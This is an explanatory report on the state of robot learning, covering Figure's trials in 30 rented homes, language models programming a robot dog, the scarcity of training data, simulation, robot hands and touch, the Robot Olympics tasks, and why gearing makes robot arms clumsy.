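Overall, Ai and colleagues estimate that robots often succeed more than 90% of the time at tasks in their training data, and 60–80% of the time at new tasks or at known tasks on a new robot. Those rates are for kitchen and laundry jobs that take a few minutes at most. Changing a wheel takes perhaps ten stages, from checking the ground to tightening the last nut. If a robot managed each stage 80% of the time and could not recover from a failure, it would finish about one job in nine (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

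### Thirty unfamiliar homes

π0.7 has also worked in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its data, where it followed far more of its instructions than the company's earlier models did. That test gave credit for each instruction separately. In September 2026 Figure set a stricter test for Helix 2.5, the humanoid model behind the 56% result mentioned in the first section.

The chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area (Adcock, 2026). The robot had three jobs there. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), it had to tidy a living room by putting 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, taking at most one minute per toy. It had to fold a towel in under three minutes, with the four corners within an inch of each other. It also had to make a bed, with the pillows and both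 corners of the duvet reaching the top third of the mattress and the cover smooth.

Figure set these rules beforehand and gave no credit for partly finished jobs. A trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. For each job, the company used one version of the model in all 30 homes, without adjusting it between them. It also kept the toys, towels and bedding out of the data for those jobs, and the scoring was blind. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, from Tencent's technology news service, adds that every model in the comparison was tested with the same starting arrangements.

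The robot completed 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A second model with the same design and task data, but without the first stage of training on Figure's human-behaviour dataset, completed 9% (8.3% according to Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*). The dataset, called Index, consists largely of videos that people make of their everyday activities with phones and wearable cameras.

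Figure had already trained the robot to tidy, fold and make beds in other places, as Market Business News also points out, so only the homes and objects were new to it. The trials therefore test whether a robot can do a known chore in a new home, not whether it can work out a new chore. According to 爱范儿, Figure's limit is that no single test task makes up more than 1.9% of Index, so Index may still contain many examples of people making beds.

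The model with the 9% result started from random numbers, whereas Helix 02 and π0.7 both started from a network already trained on images and text. The comparison therefore shows that Index is far better than no general training, but not that it is better than the usual training on images and text, because no model in the comparison had that. A more useful claim for this question is that Helix 2.5, with half as much task data, did as well in the 30 homes as Helix 02 did at the single site where Figure trained it. But that compares two different models in different places.

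A robot can have a success rate of only 56% for whole jobs even if it does each part well. If it deals with each toy correctly 96% of the time, independently of the others, it will clear a room of 14 toys 56% of the time (0.96¹⁴ ≈ 0.56). To clear 99% of rooms, it could miss only about one toy in 1,400. That would be a large improvement, and according to Market Business News, Figure itself warns that general humanoid robotics is not solved.

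### Language models at the controls

A general language model, the kind behind chatbots, can also control a robot without special training on movements. It can write a program for the robot or choose among commands the robot already has.

In August 2025, Anthropic split eight of its researchers, none of them roboticists, into two teams and asked them to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use the language model Claude took about half as long as the other, according to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025). Claude could not yet do the job alone, and got stuck connecting to the dog.

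By the following June, Claude could do most of the work itself. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the model took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials. The team that used Claude had taken 181 minutes, and the team that worked without it had taken 361.

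The model still failed to fetch the ball. It got the dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but couldn't control it well enough to bring it back. To do this well, the program has to detect when the ball drifts, relate the drift to the last push and adjust the next one. The human teams' programs had failed at this too, although people steering the dog with a handheld controller could do it after some practice. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked, so the dog itself was capable of the task.

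The tasks that went twenty times faster were connecting to a camera and a laser scanner, writing a control program and detecting a ball in an image. Ilie and colleagues acknowledge that this is software work, and note that no task required the model to develop low-level control of the robot's movements. They think it very likely that current models could program the fetching, given more time and supporting software. This is a developer's forecast about its own product, but it took less than a year for models to go from failing to connect to finishing in ten minutes.

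In practice, robots often combine the two approaches. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson et al., 2025) describes the usual arrangement in advanced robots, where a language model does the high-level reasoning and a vision-language-action model moves the arms. The benchmark, from the company Andon Labs, tests the language model separately, which is useful because when a robot with both models fails to bring the butter, it is hard to tell whether the plan or the grip was at fault. People did better than the language models on this test in October 2025, but the models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

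The same division makes sense for a wheel change. A language model can list the steps and perhaps work out what to do about a missing locking key, but a model that takes several seconds to answer can't catch a wheel as it slides off the studs. The faster model has to do that, and the results so far suggest it is the weaker of the two.

### How to read a demonstration

A video of a robot making a bed shows that the robot made that bed once. If a robot succeeds only one time in twenty, a company that films 50 attempts has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of getting at least one good take. Viewers can't tell that take from a reliable robot's normal performance.

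Viewers also can't always tell who is controlling a robot, as with Tesla's drink-mixing robots. A demonstration by the Chinese company XPeng left people wondering whether the robot was a person in a suit, according to eWeek's *Figure's Humanoid Robot Picks Up Toys, Wipes Surfaces in New Demo*. Even when a robot is working alone, the video doesn't show whether it practised with the same bed the day before. The two success rates Shi described for the air fryer came from the same task, and a viewer couldn't have known how much work had gone into the instructions.

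Figure released four hours of footage of its robots working in the rented homes, which is much better than a one-minute clip. But four hours spread over 420 trials would average 34 seconds each, hardly enough time to pick up 13 toys, so the footage probably leaves out most of the trials.

Written results are better evidence, provided they include the number of attempts and a definition of success fixed in advance. They should also include how often people helped, how long the job took, and what the training data had in common with the test. Figure's trials do well on most of these points. Their main weakness is that Figure chose the jobs, ran the trials and scored them. Physical Intelligence and Anthropic also tested their own models. Even an honest company can lean towards the favourable choice in each of the many small decisions a test requires, such as which chores to include and how long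 to allow.

Three successes in three trials are weak evidence of reliability, because a system that works only 37% of the time will manage that one time in twenty. A convincing test of a tyre-changing robot would use cars and roadsides picked by somebody outside the company, and would count a failure whenever a person had to step in. Sixty wheel changes in a row without a failure would show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the robot fails less than one time in twenty.

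## Why is robot training data scarce?

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. No comparable archive exists for physical work, because hardly anyone records their movements except to train a robot. Robotics companies therefore have to produce most of their recordings themselves, and each method is either expensive or leaves out some information.

### What text and video leave out

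Suppose a robot had to learn to undo wheel nuts from a repair manual and a thousand online videos. The manual gives the order of the steps. The videos show the wrench turning, but not how hard the mechanic is pushing or the slight give he feels when a stud is about to snap. His hand often blocks the view as the socket goes over the nut.

The videos also lack the joint commands included in π0.7's training recordings. Software can roughly estimate where a person's hand went. But in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) calls accurately recovering finger movements from 2D video a grand challenge that he doesn't expect anyone to solve in the foreseeable future. Even a perfect estimate would describe the movement of a human arm, which differs from a robot's in its joints and strength.

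Recordings of skilled people also contain few examples of recovering from mistakes, while a robot makes mistakes often, and different ones from people. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) measured the effect on folding clothes. The robot's success rate rose from 34% with 30 hours of demonstrations to 84% with 120 hours, but was no higher with 160 hours (82%). The remaining failures began in positions that the robot reached only when it worked alone, so more demonstrations couldn't help. People had to step in during the robot's own attempts and record the corrections.

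### The 100,000-year gap

In an editorial in the journal Science Robotics, Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large AI model. The largest dataset from remotely controlled robots held about one year of data.

The editorial doesn't show the sum, but it is easy to redo. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute. At those rates, 20 trillion tokens would take

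20 × 10¹² ÷ 1.3 ÷ 300 ≈ 51 billion minutes ≈ 97,500 years

for a reader who never sleeps. Large models train on many trillions of tokens, so Goldberg's figure is about right. It depends heavily on the model, though. Llama 2, an older model, trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives less than 10,000 years.

The figure of one year has become outdated faster. In November 2025, Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* claimed 270,000 hours of recordings, with 10,000 more added each week, and said robotics was "no longer limited by data". By April 2026 the company claimed half a million hours, or 57 years. The gap is still more than a thousandfold, and closing it at 10,000 hours a week would take about 1,700 years. The company has also said that its base models learned from people wearing recording devices and not from robots, so on a strict definition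 none of this is robot data.

Robotics researcher Chris Paxton answered Goldberg with his own estimate in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* He set Llama 2's 2 trillion training tokens as the target and counted only ten useful tokens per second of robot work, because successive camera frames are so alike. With a generous allowance for wasted time, he estimated that collecting the data would take 70,000 robot-years, or 70 years for a fleet of 1,000 robots. Paxton then assumed ten years of simulation and ten years of human video for every year of robot data. He divided by ten for each, which reduced the fleet's time to 0.7 years.

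However, if simulation and video each add the equivalent of ten years to one year of robot data, the total is 21 years, so collecting 70 years' worth would take a little over three years. The lower answer requires simulation and video to multiply each other's value, and Paxton acknowledges that he is assuming they combine well. He also accepts that the hard part may be the contact between gripper and object, which would require more real robot data. Still, a large company could manage three years of collection and the roughly one billion dollars he estimates for the fleet.

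Neither calculation shows how much data a robot needs. Robots may need more than language models do because there are far more possible movements than possible sentences, as Goldberg told 80,000 Hours. But they may need less, because a model such as π0.7 starts from a network that already recognises fridges and cups.

Roboticists disagree about whether more data is the right aim. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a debate in which Daniela Rus argued that nobody can write down the physics of a job like folding laundry, so robots have to learn it from examples. Aude Billard replied that real-world data are scarce and tasks vary endlessly, and that collecting data without an underlying structure risks producing brittle robots. Goldberg expects the data approach to succeed eventually but disputes how soon. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing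 as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he said that robot surgeons and butlers would not arrive even within ten years.

### Teleoperation

When a person steers a robot through a task, a computer can record the camera images and the position of every motor, which are the data needed for training. AgiBot, a robot maker in Shanghai, opened a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" in 2024 to collect these recordings. Its operators steer robots through tasks in purpose-built rooms, including a mock convenience store, according to an Economist article that Hindustan Times carried in December 2026.

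The main cost is labour, because an operator records at most eight hours of data in eight hours of work. If 10,000 operators each recorded 2,000 hours a year, they would need about 44 years to reach Goldberg's 100,000 years of data. The equipment has become much cheaper. In *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, Paxton says a complete mobile kit with four arms costs a little over $30,000, about the price of a single research arm when he was a student.

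Operators are also clumsier with a robot than with their own hands. They usually can't feel what the robot touches, they see the scene through cameras, and the robot responds with a delay. Generalist AI blames these problems for slow and jerky recordings. It has an interest in promoting the alternative, but the human operators compared with π0.7 in the shirt-folding test faced the same problems. Recordings from a mock shop are also limited because its shelves are always the same.

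### People wearing sensors

Companies can collect training data without a robot by recording people directly. Asimov, a start-up in San Francisco, pays people to work covered in sensors, and sometimes offers to pay an employee's entire salary. It also runs a cleaning company, The Economist reports. The first three-hour clean is free, and later visits start at $10 an hour, apparently because a second recording of the same home is worth less to the company than the first.

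Sensors can capture some of what video misses. Rus's group at MIT records fingertip pressure while volunteers chop vegetables and pour liquids. But a robot can make full use of these readings only if its own fingers can sense pressure in a similar way.

*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) tests how much Physical Intelligence's robots gain from recordings of people. The researchers chose four tasks for which the robots lacked some particular experience, and recorded 14 hours in total of people demonstrating what was missing. For example, the robots had packed eggs into cartons but had never sorted them by colour. People wearing cameras on their heads and wrists sorted eggs, and the researchers trained a predecessor of π0.7 on an equal mix of these recordings and robot recordings of ordinary egg packing.

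The robot's sorting accuracy rose from 57% to 78%. Its success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home rose from 32% to 71%, and at tidying a dresser from 25% to 50%. Clearing unfamiliar objects off a table improved less, from 53% to 63%.

The gains depended on the model's earlier robot training. The human recordings didn't help when the researchers started from a model with no robot training, or with only a quarter of the usual variety of robot data, but they helped a great deal when it had trained on the full variety. In this experiment, human video made robot data more valuable but did not replace it. The model also had to learn when to close the gripper from robot data alone, because the researchers found it too hard to judge from images how far a human hand was open.

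The experiment is weak evidence about YouTube videos because the people in it repeated set tasks and kept their hands in view of the cameras, which few people do in ordinary videos.

Generalist AI's results suggest that robot data may matter less than Physical Intelligence found. Its GEN-1 model, from April 2026, learned from half a million hours of recordings from wearable devices, then from about one hour of robot data per job. By the company's figures, GEN-1 averaged 99% success on its chosen tasks, such as folding boxes and packing phones, compared with 64% for its previous model and 19% without general training. The company acknowledges that success was below 99% on other tasks it tried. The results may differ from Physical Intelligence's because Generalist AI used over 30,000 times as many hours of recordings (half a million, compared with 14), or because its devices record the grip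 better than a camera can.

### The blind gymnast

Simulation produces data for the cost of computer time, and the data include every force and joint movement, but the simulated forces may be wrong. The Economist reports that Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls one result the "blind gymnast" problem. A robot that has perfected a routine in simulation performs it like a blindfolded gymnast, impressively until something such as a kerb or a small child gets in the way.

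Acrobatics transfer fairly well from simulation to real robots because they depend mostly on the robot's own body, which its maker can measure, and on a few contacts with a hard floor. Friction shows why handling objects is different. A foot slips when the sideways force on it exceeds μ times the downward force, where μ is the coefficient of friction. As an illustration, if a landing robot pushes sideways with a fifth of its downward force, its foot holds on a simulated floor with μ = 0.5. It still holds if the real floor has μ = 0.3.

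Now suppose the robot lifts a 300-gram paper cup of coffee between two fingers. Friction at the fingertips has to carry the weight, so each finger must press with at least

N = mg / 2μ

where m is the cup's mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. This comes to about 3 newtons if μ is 0.5 and about 5 if it is 0.3. A robot that learned in simulation to press with 4 newtons will drop the real cup, and one that presses with 15 to be safe may crush it.

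Soft objects are even harder to simulate. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid cup, but a towel can bend at any point and touch itself, so a simulator has to track thousands of points and estimate how stiff the cloth is between them. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

The usual remedy is to vary the simulation. Programmers can randomly change the friction or the position of kerbs, and the robot learns to cope with the whole range. This works for problems the programmers have thought of and can model.

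World models are meant to remove that limit. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what a scene will look like after each action, so a robot can practise in the predicted scenes. The network learns how a towel behaves from video, so nobody has to write equations for it. Waymo and Wayve already train driverless cars this way. But world models struggle with situations outside their training data, The Economist reports. If hardly any recordings show a towel sliding off a table, the model will predict the slide badly, and a robot that practises with it will learn the wrong response. So a world model can get more training out of a set of recordings, but it doesn't remove the need to collect them.

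### Robots already at work

Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots doing work that customers pay for. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, has gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. The data comes from real friction and collisions.

But these data record the same short job over and over, since 100 million packages in 22 years is one every seven seconds. Factory robots' work is usually even more repetitive. A general-purpose robot would record much more varied work, but companies can't collect those data from customers until the robot is good enough to sell. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering, with people on call to help, until a robot is good enough for one job, then moving it on to similar jobs. Humanoids have barely started this process. Entertainment, research and data gathering together accounted for over 60% of those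 shipped in the first half of 2026, according to the research firm Counterpoint.

A large fleet could change the numbers quickly. The head of a Californian robotics company told The Economist that 10,000 robots could gather training data much faster than YouTube accumulates video. If each robot works 16 hours a day, the fleet records

10,000 × 16 × 365 = 58.4 million hours a year

or about 111 hours every minute. For years YouTube has given its upload rate as more than 500 hours a minute, which is about 263 million hours a year, and the current rate may be higher. On a plain count of hours, then, the claim is wrong by a factor of at least four and a half, and it would take about 45,000 robots to make it true.

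If each robot has four cameras and each camera counts separately, the fleet would record 234 million hours, which is close to YouTube's total. If only useful recordings count, which is probably what the speaker meant, the claim is true unless more than a fifth of YouTube's uploads show somebody handling objects in a way that a robot could learn from. The fleet's recordings also include the joint movements. The fleet would pass Goldberg's 100,000 years of data in about 15 years. But these estimates count every hour as equally useful, and 10,000 robots in similar warehouses would mostly record the same things.

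### What more data buys

Several groups published measurements in 2026 of how performance grows with data. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained models at Nvidia on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person human video. The error in predicting human hand movements fell by about the same amount each time the data doubled, and real robots did better at jobs such as unscrewing bottle caps. This predictability is encouraging, but each equal improvement requires twice as much additional data as the one before. The robots still needed demonstrations of their own, usually 100 per job.

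*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a more uneven benefit. The researchers kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video a hundredfold, to about 1,850 hours. The error in predicting where a robot's wrist should go fell by 10 to 20%, but predictions of finger movements did not consistently improve. In simulated kitchen tasks, one type of model's success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8% and another's from 39.6% to 45.4%. Each figure comes from 240 trials, so either rise alone could be due to chance, though both models improved. The study's largest dataset was less than a tenth the size of Nvidia's, so predicting finger movements may require more video.

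Variety had a much bigger effect. When Yuan and colleagues took their human video from a single source, the wrist error was about three to six times higher than with a similar amount from several sources. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) found the same pattern in simulated cup stacking, where extra demonstrations in the same scenes soon stopped helping, while the same number spread over more scenes kept improving the results. This fits Asimov's prices and suggests that total hours are a poor measure of the data gap.

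Even varied data may not be enough for precise work. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to push a peg into a hole, with gaps from 10 mm down to 4 mm. Halving the failure rate took about 2.6 times as many demonstrations at 10 mm and about 38 times as many at 4 mm, according to their fitted curves. The curves also imply that no number of demonstrations would be enough for gaps below about 2.35 mm. The stud holes in the earlier wheel example leave a gap of only 2 mm in total.

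That limit applies to one simulated arm trained with one standard learning method, and Xiaomi's robot does finer work with real nuts. Xu and colleagues also found that a wrist camera let the arm manage tighter gaps, so for a job like fitting a wheel, a better sensor may help more than another thousand demonstrations.

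## What do robot hands and arms still lack?

A robot can learn only movements that its joints allow and react only to what its sensors detect. In September 2025 Rodney Brooks argued that today's humanoids would never become dexterous, because dexterity depends on touch, which nobody records. Three months later, a robot with a simple gripper and no touch sensors turned a key in a lock and made a peanut butter sandwich.

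### A human hand and three robot hands

In the table below, the human hand's degrees of freedom and grip strength come from *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (Fabisch, Zai El Amri and colleagues, 2025), and the number of touch receptors in its hairless skin comes from *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (Brooks).

The figures for robot hands below are the manufacturers' claims. Honda and AgiBot's *OmniHand Technical Specifications* (2026) describe their own products. Chris Paxton, who surveys the field in *Robot Hands Are Getting Better*, thinks the Wave, from the Singapore company Sharpa, is probably the best hand on the market. Some of the Wave's specifications come from Liarokapis (2025) and Aigazine's *SharpaWave's 22-DoF Robotic Hand Achieves Human-Level Dexterity*. The human tapping speed is a typical result in clinical tests.

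| Hand | Degrees of freedom | Touch | Strength | Speed | Durability | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 24 | about 17,000 receptors | whole-hand grip up to 662 N | about 5 finger taps a second | heals itself | Fabisch and colleagues; Brooks |
| Sharpa Wave | 22 powered | about 1,000 sensing points per fingertip; detects 0.005 N | over 20 N at a fingertip | over 4 movements a second | 1 million grips | Paxton; Liarokapis; Aigazine |
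| Honda | 16 powered | 288 channels | 50 N at a fingertip for 150 seconds | joints turn 180° a second | over 450,000 cycles | Honda |
| AgiBot OmniHand | 16, of which 10 powered | resolves 0.1 N | five-finger grip of at least 5 kg (49 N) | opens or closes in 0.5 seconds | – | AgiBot |

The strengths are hard to compare because some tests measure the press of one fingertip and others the squeeze of the whole hand. The human and OmniHand figures are the most comparable. The human figure, for a man in his late twenties at the 90th percentile of strength, is more than 13 times the OmniHand's guaranteed minimum. As for durability, a hand that closed every five seconds, day and night, would reach a million grips in 58 days.

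The Wave matches Brooks's figure of about 1,000 touch receptors in each human fingertip, but not Paxton's figure of about 2,500 per square centimetre. Heise online reports that the Wave's sensors are at its fingertips, whereas people also have receptors all over the palm.

Paxton concludes that the best robot hands now roughly match human hands in dexterity and sensing, but not in strength, robustness or ease of manufacture. Newman is less impressed. He notes that some robot hands have as many as 27 degrees of freedom, but none comes close to the human hand's full combination of abilities, and nobody has yet made dense fingertip sensors that withstand heavy use.

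Price is another obstacle. A Wave often costs over $50,000, about as much as an entire humanoid from a large Chinese maker. But cheaper designs are arriving. Paxton describes an open-source hand, CRAFT, that costs about $600 in parts and can pick up a raspberry without crushing it.

### What counts as dexterity

The Economist goes further than Paxton, saying in the article carried by Hindustan Times that the top hands "match, or surpass" human dexterity. But Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, says in the same article that robot hands can't match human ones for sensitivity. People can easily find a grain of sand by touch, or notice a small difference in temperature between two objects.

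Both statements can be true if dexterity means the range and speed of finger movements. A robot hand can have as many joints as a human hand and move them as fast, yet detect much less about the object it is holding. By this definition, though, a hand can be very dexterous without being much good at any particular job.

Liconti, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands*, propose measuring what a hand can actually do. Their benchmark, POMDAR, has 18 tasks that a laboratory can make with a 3D printer. Twelve involve moving an object within the hand, such as working a pair of chopsticks or removing a screw, and six involve picking something up and holding on to it. Each task has a score:

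Score = 0.8 × correctness + 0.2 × speed

Correctness is the share of the task that the hand completes, and speed is the average time of six human volunteers divided by the robot's time. A typical person therefore scores about 1. A hand that completed the whole task at a quarter of human speed would score 0.85, so a robot can score close to 1 while working much more slowly than a person.

The researchers tested an open-source hand called ORCA, which an operator controlled remotely with motion-capture gloves. They locked some of its joints to compare four versions with 5 to 16 degrees of freedom, usually over 20 trials per task. More joints generally helped, but the benefit depended on the task. A third finger made grasping much steadier, but a fourth and fifth added little. Using chopsticks required fingers that could spread sideways. The simplest version removed a screw about as well as the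 full hand did.

None of the versions could reliably keep turning a suspended object in its fingers. The ORCA has fewer joints than the Wave, so a better hand might manage this. The controls also affect the scores. In two of the tasks, scores fell when the operator switched from the gloves to a headset that tracked the fingers by camera, because the fingers hid one another from the camera. A POMDAR score therefore reflects the hand, the controls and the operator together.

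Robots don't need human-like hands for every job. Fabisch and colleagues reviewed 125 papers and found that simple mechanisms were enough to move objects within the hand, although more complex hands could do a wider variety of tasks. Boston Dynamics gave its humanoid Atlas three-fingered hands, with one finger serving as an opposable thumb, according to Popular Science's *Robot hands are becoming more human*. But a hand's shape does rule out some jobs. *DexSuite* (2026) rates only five of its 11 test tasks as ones a simple gripper could attempt.

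Research on artificial limbs, cited by Fabisch and colleagues, found that a flexible wrist was more important than dexterous fingers. People without a flexible wrist compensate by moving their arm and trunk, but a robot bolted to a table can do this only partly.

### Brooks's case for touch

Brooks argues that speech recognition, image labelling and language models all learned from data that engineers had first processed, so their success doesn't show that a large network can learn almost anything from enough raw data. The engineers divided sound into frequency bands, arranged pixels in a grid and broke text into tokens. They could do this because people had already worked out how to capture, store and transmit speech, pictures and words so that other people could understand them. Nobody has worked this out for touch, so there is no standard recording of what a fingertip feels and no way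 to play one back.

Brooks then argues that people need touch to be dexterous. In an experiment at Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she repeatedly failed to pick up a match and took about four times as long. He concludes that Figure and Tesla, which were training humanoids on video of people's hands, were collecting the wrong data. He thinks the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

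The experiment is good evidence that touch makes people faster and surer. But the woman still lit the match, using her eyes and the feeling she had left in the rest of her hand. The argument about data is weaker, because three successes that relied on hand-designed processing don't prove that touch needs it too. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and he says investors ask him why it isn't building humanoids.

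Cost is a simpler reason for companies to train on images. In Sacra's interview *Mike Xia, CEO of Anvil Robotics, on humanoid vs. non-humanoid robots*, Xia says a complete camera costs about $12. A sensor that measures force and torque costs thousands of dollars.

A camera also misses many of the rapid changes in touch that human skin detects. Some receptors in the skin respond to vibrations of 40 to 500 hertz or more, which helps people use tools, and others respond when an object just starts to slip. Fabisch and colleagues describe sensors made by GelSight that film a soft gel as it deforms, at up to 30 pictures a second, which is too slow to properly follow vibrations above 15 hertz. Another company, Contactile, makes sensors that take up to 1,000 readings a second, but no design for touch sensors is widely accepted.

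Speed matters most when something goes wrong. *In good hands* gives the example of a slipping package, which a robot may need to steady within milliseconds. An object that slips free falls half a millimetre in 10 milliseconds. π0.7 can take about half a second to switch to a new set of movements, and in that time the object would fall 1.2 metres.

### The Robot Olympics

Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks, had similar doubts about learning from demonstrations. He said it lacks force feedback and a sense of touch, allows only limited control of the fingers, and is precise only to about one to three centimetres. In September 2025 he published the "Humanoid Olympic Games", 15 household tasks that he chose because he thought robots would have to overcome those weaknesses to do them. The tasks are grouped into five events, each with bronze, silver and gold levels. Brooks cited them in his article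 as things any eight-year-old can do, so they are a fair test of his argument.

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes the company's attempt that December. The company further trained π0.6, a predecessor of π0.7, on demonstrations of each task, and most tasks needed less than nine hours of data. The robots had cameras and two-fingered grippers.

The company's robots completed 11 of the 15 tasks, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. They reached gold level in three of the five events by going through a self-closing door with a lever handle, using a key, and washing a greasy pan. They reached silver in the other two by turning a sock inside out, which took about eight hours of data, and by picking up imitation dog mess with a plastic bag. They also made a peanut butter sandwich, a silver-level task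 that the company thinks was harder than using the key.

On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. The company also trained an ordinary vision-language model on the demonstrations, without π0.6's earlier robot training. That model never completed a task and got 9% of the way on average. Nine hours of data are therefore enough only for a model that has already learned from many other robot tasks.

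Two of the gold tasks were physically impossible for these robots. They couldn't turn a dress shirt the right way out and hang it up, because the gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. They also couldn't peel an orange with the bare gripper. The robot managed this with a metal tool, but that broke the rules, so the company didn't count it.

Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. He had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more, and had thought that using a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensing. The robots had no force sensing, but they had cameras on their wrists, which Holson says let them see force indirectly. For example, they could see the knife move down and crush the bread as they spread peanut butter.

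If, for illustration, the rubber on a finger acts as a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, a force of one newton squashes it by half a millimetre, which a camera a few centimetres away could probably see. A force of 0.005 newtons, the smallest the Wave is meant to detect, squashes it by 0.0025 millimetres, which the camera would almost certainly miss. The camera also can't see a contact that the fingers hide, such as a nut meeting a thread.

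The results count against part of Brooks's argument, because robots can do more fine work without a sense of touch than he or Holson expected, at least about half the time. The results don't directly test his claim about videos of people, because these robots learned from teleoperation. Figure's 30-home trials are a closer test, since Helix 2.5 learned mostly from recordings of people. But the chores in those trials require much less precision than using a key.

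Brooks's forecast is about profitable products, so a laboratory demonstration can't refute it. He told Scientific American in 2026 that people see a robot perform well at one thing and wrongly assume it has the general competence of a human. Holson makes a similar point about the Olympics, warning that the same robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock. Even so, he now expects home robots to take at least six years, down from at least 15.

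A robot with a different hand may already have done one of the two impossible tasks. The Chinese company Xingdong Era claimed in April 2026 that its robot had peeled an orange without tools, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). If the claim is true, the obstacle to peeling the orange was probably the shape of the gripper and not the learning method.

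### Why gears make an arm clumsy

Small electric motors spin fast but produce little torque, or turning force, while a robot's joints need to turn slowly with a lot of it. Gears lower the speed and raise the torque. With a gear ratio of N, the motor turns N times for each turn of the joint, so the joint moves at 1/N of the motor's speed. Power is torque times speed, and without friction the joint would receive all the motor's power, so its torque would be N times the motor's.

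A motor might produce 1.5 newton metres of torque at 600 revolutions a minute (the numbers from here on are again illustrative). With a gear ratio of 100 to 1, it gives the joint 150 newton metres, enough for a shoulder to hold a car wheel at arm's length, but a quarter turn takes two and a half seconds. With a ratio of 10 to 1, a quarter turn takes a quarter of a second, but the joint gets only 15 newton metres.

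The gears also make the motor's spinning part, the rotor, seem much heavier than it is. Inertia is resistance to a change in speed. If the rotor's inertia is J and the joint turns at speed ω, the rotor turns at Nω, so its energy is

½J(Nω)² = ½(N²J)ω²

This is the energy of an object with inertia N²J turning at the joint's speed. Engineers call N²J the reflected inertia. It grows with the square of the gear ratio because the gears make the rotor spin N times as fast as the joint, and kinetic energy depends on speed squared.

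A motor rotor with an inertia of 0.00005 kg·m² has a reflected inertia of 0.005 kg·m² at a gear ratio of 10 to 1 and 0.5 kg·m² at 100 to 1. A 5 kg arm 60 cm long has an inertia of about 0.6 kg·m² when it swings from the shoulder, so the rotor adds less than 1% to the arm's inertia at the low ratio and over 80% at the high ratio. At the same speed, the arm with the high ratio hits an object with about 80% more kinetic energy.

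Friction makes a highly geared arm poor at feeling contact. If friction in the motor and the first gears resists with 0.02 newton metres, a push on the arm has to overcome that amount multiplied by the gear ratio before the motor turns. At 100 to 1, that is 2 newton metres at the joint, or about 3 newtons at a hand 60 cm away. A push as strong as the weight of a full paper cup might not turn the motor, and the robot could not detect it by monitoring the motor. At 10 to 1, a push of about a third of a newton would turn it.

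Reflected inertia is a bigger problem in fingers than in arms because fingers have no room for large motors. Suppose a motor inside a finger produces 0.01 newton metres and has a rotor inertia of 0.0000001 kg·m². To press with 20 newtons at a fingertip 8 cm from the joint, it needs a gear ratio of 160 to 1. Gearing multiplies the rotor's inertia at the joint by the square of that ratio, making it about 24 times the inertia of a 50-gram finger. When the finger strikes an object, most of the inertia behind the impact therefore comes from the rotor.

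One solution is to put the motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with tendons, as the human body does. This allows slim, light fingers, but tendons stretch, rub and break. The design also moves the motors' weight to the forearm rather than removing it. Shadow Robot's *Shadow Dexterous Hand E Technical Specification* (2025) lists the hand and forearm together at 4.3 kg, and the hand can hold up to 4 kg. Sharpa instead puts small, highly geared motors in the hand and relies on software to make the joints yield when pushed.

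### What electric drives changed

Many of the strongest older robots were hydraulic, with joints moved by pressurised fluid. Fabisch and colleagues give a power of about 2,000 watts per kilogram for hydraulic actuators, 500 for muscle and 100 for ordinary electric motors. Electric motors are popular anyway because they are cheaper to maintain and often more compact.

The main improvement in legged robots came from a type of electric drive that began to replace heavy hydraulics in 2016, according to Quanta Magazine. It combines a strong motor with a low gear ratio, typically below 10 to 1. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, and such low gearing loses hardly any of that torque to friction. The robot can therefore estimate the force on its foot from the current alone, without a separate force sensor. The joint also yields when something hits it, which is why Sangbae Kim's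 actuators, an early example of this design, survive knocks.

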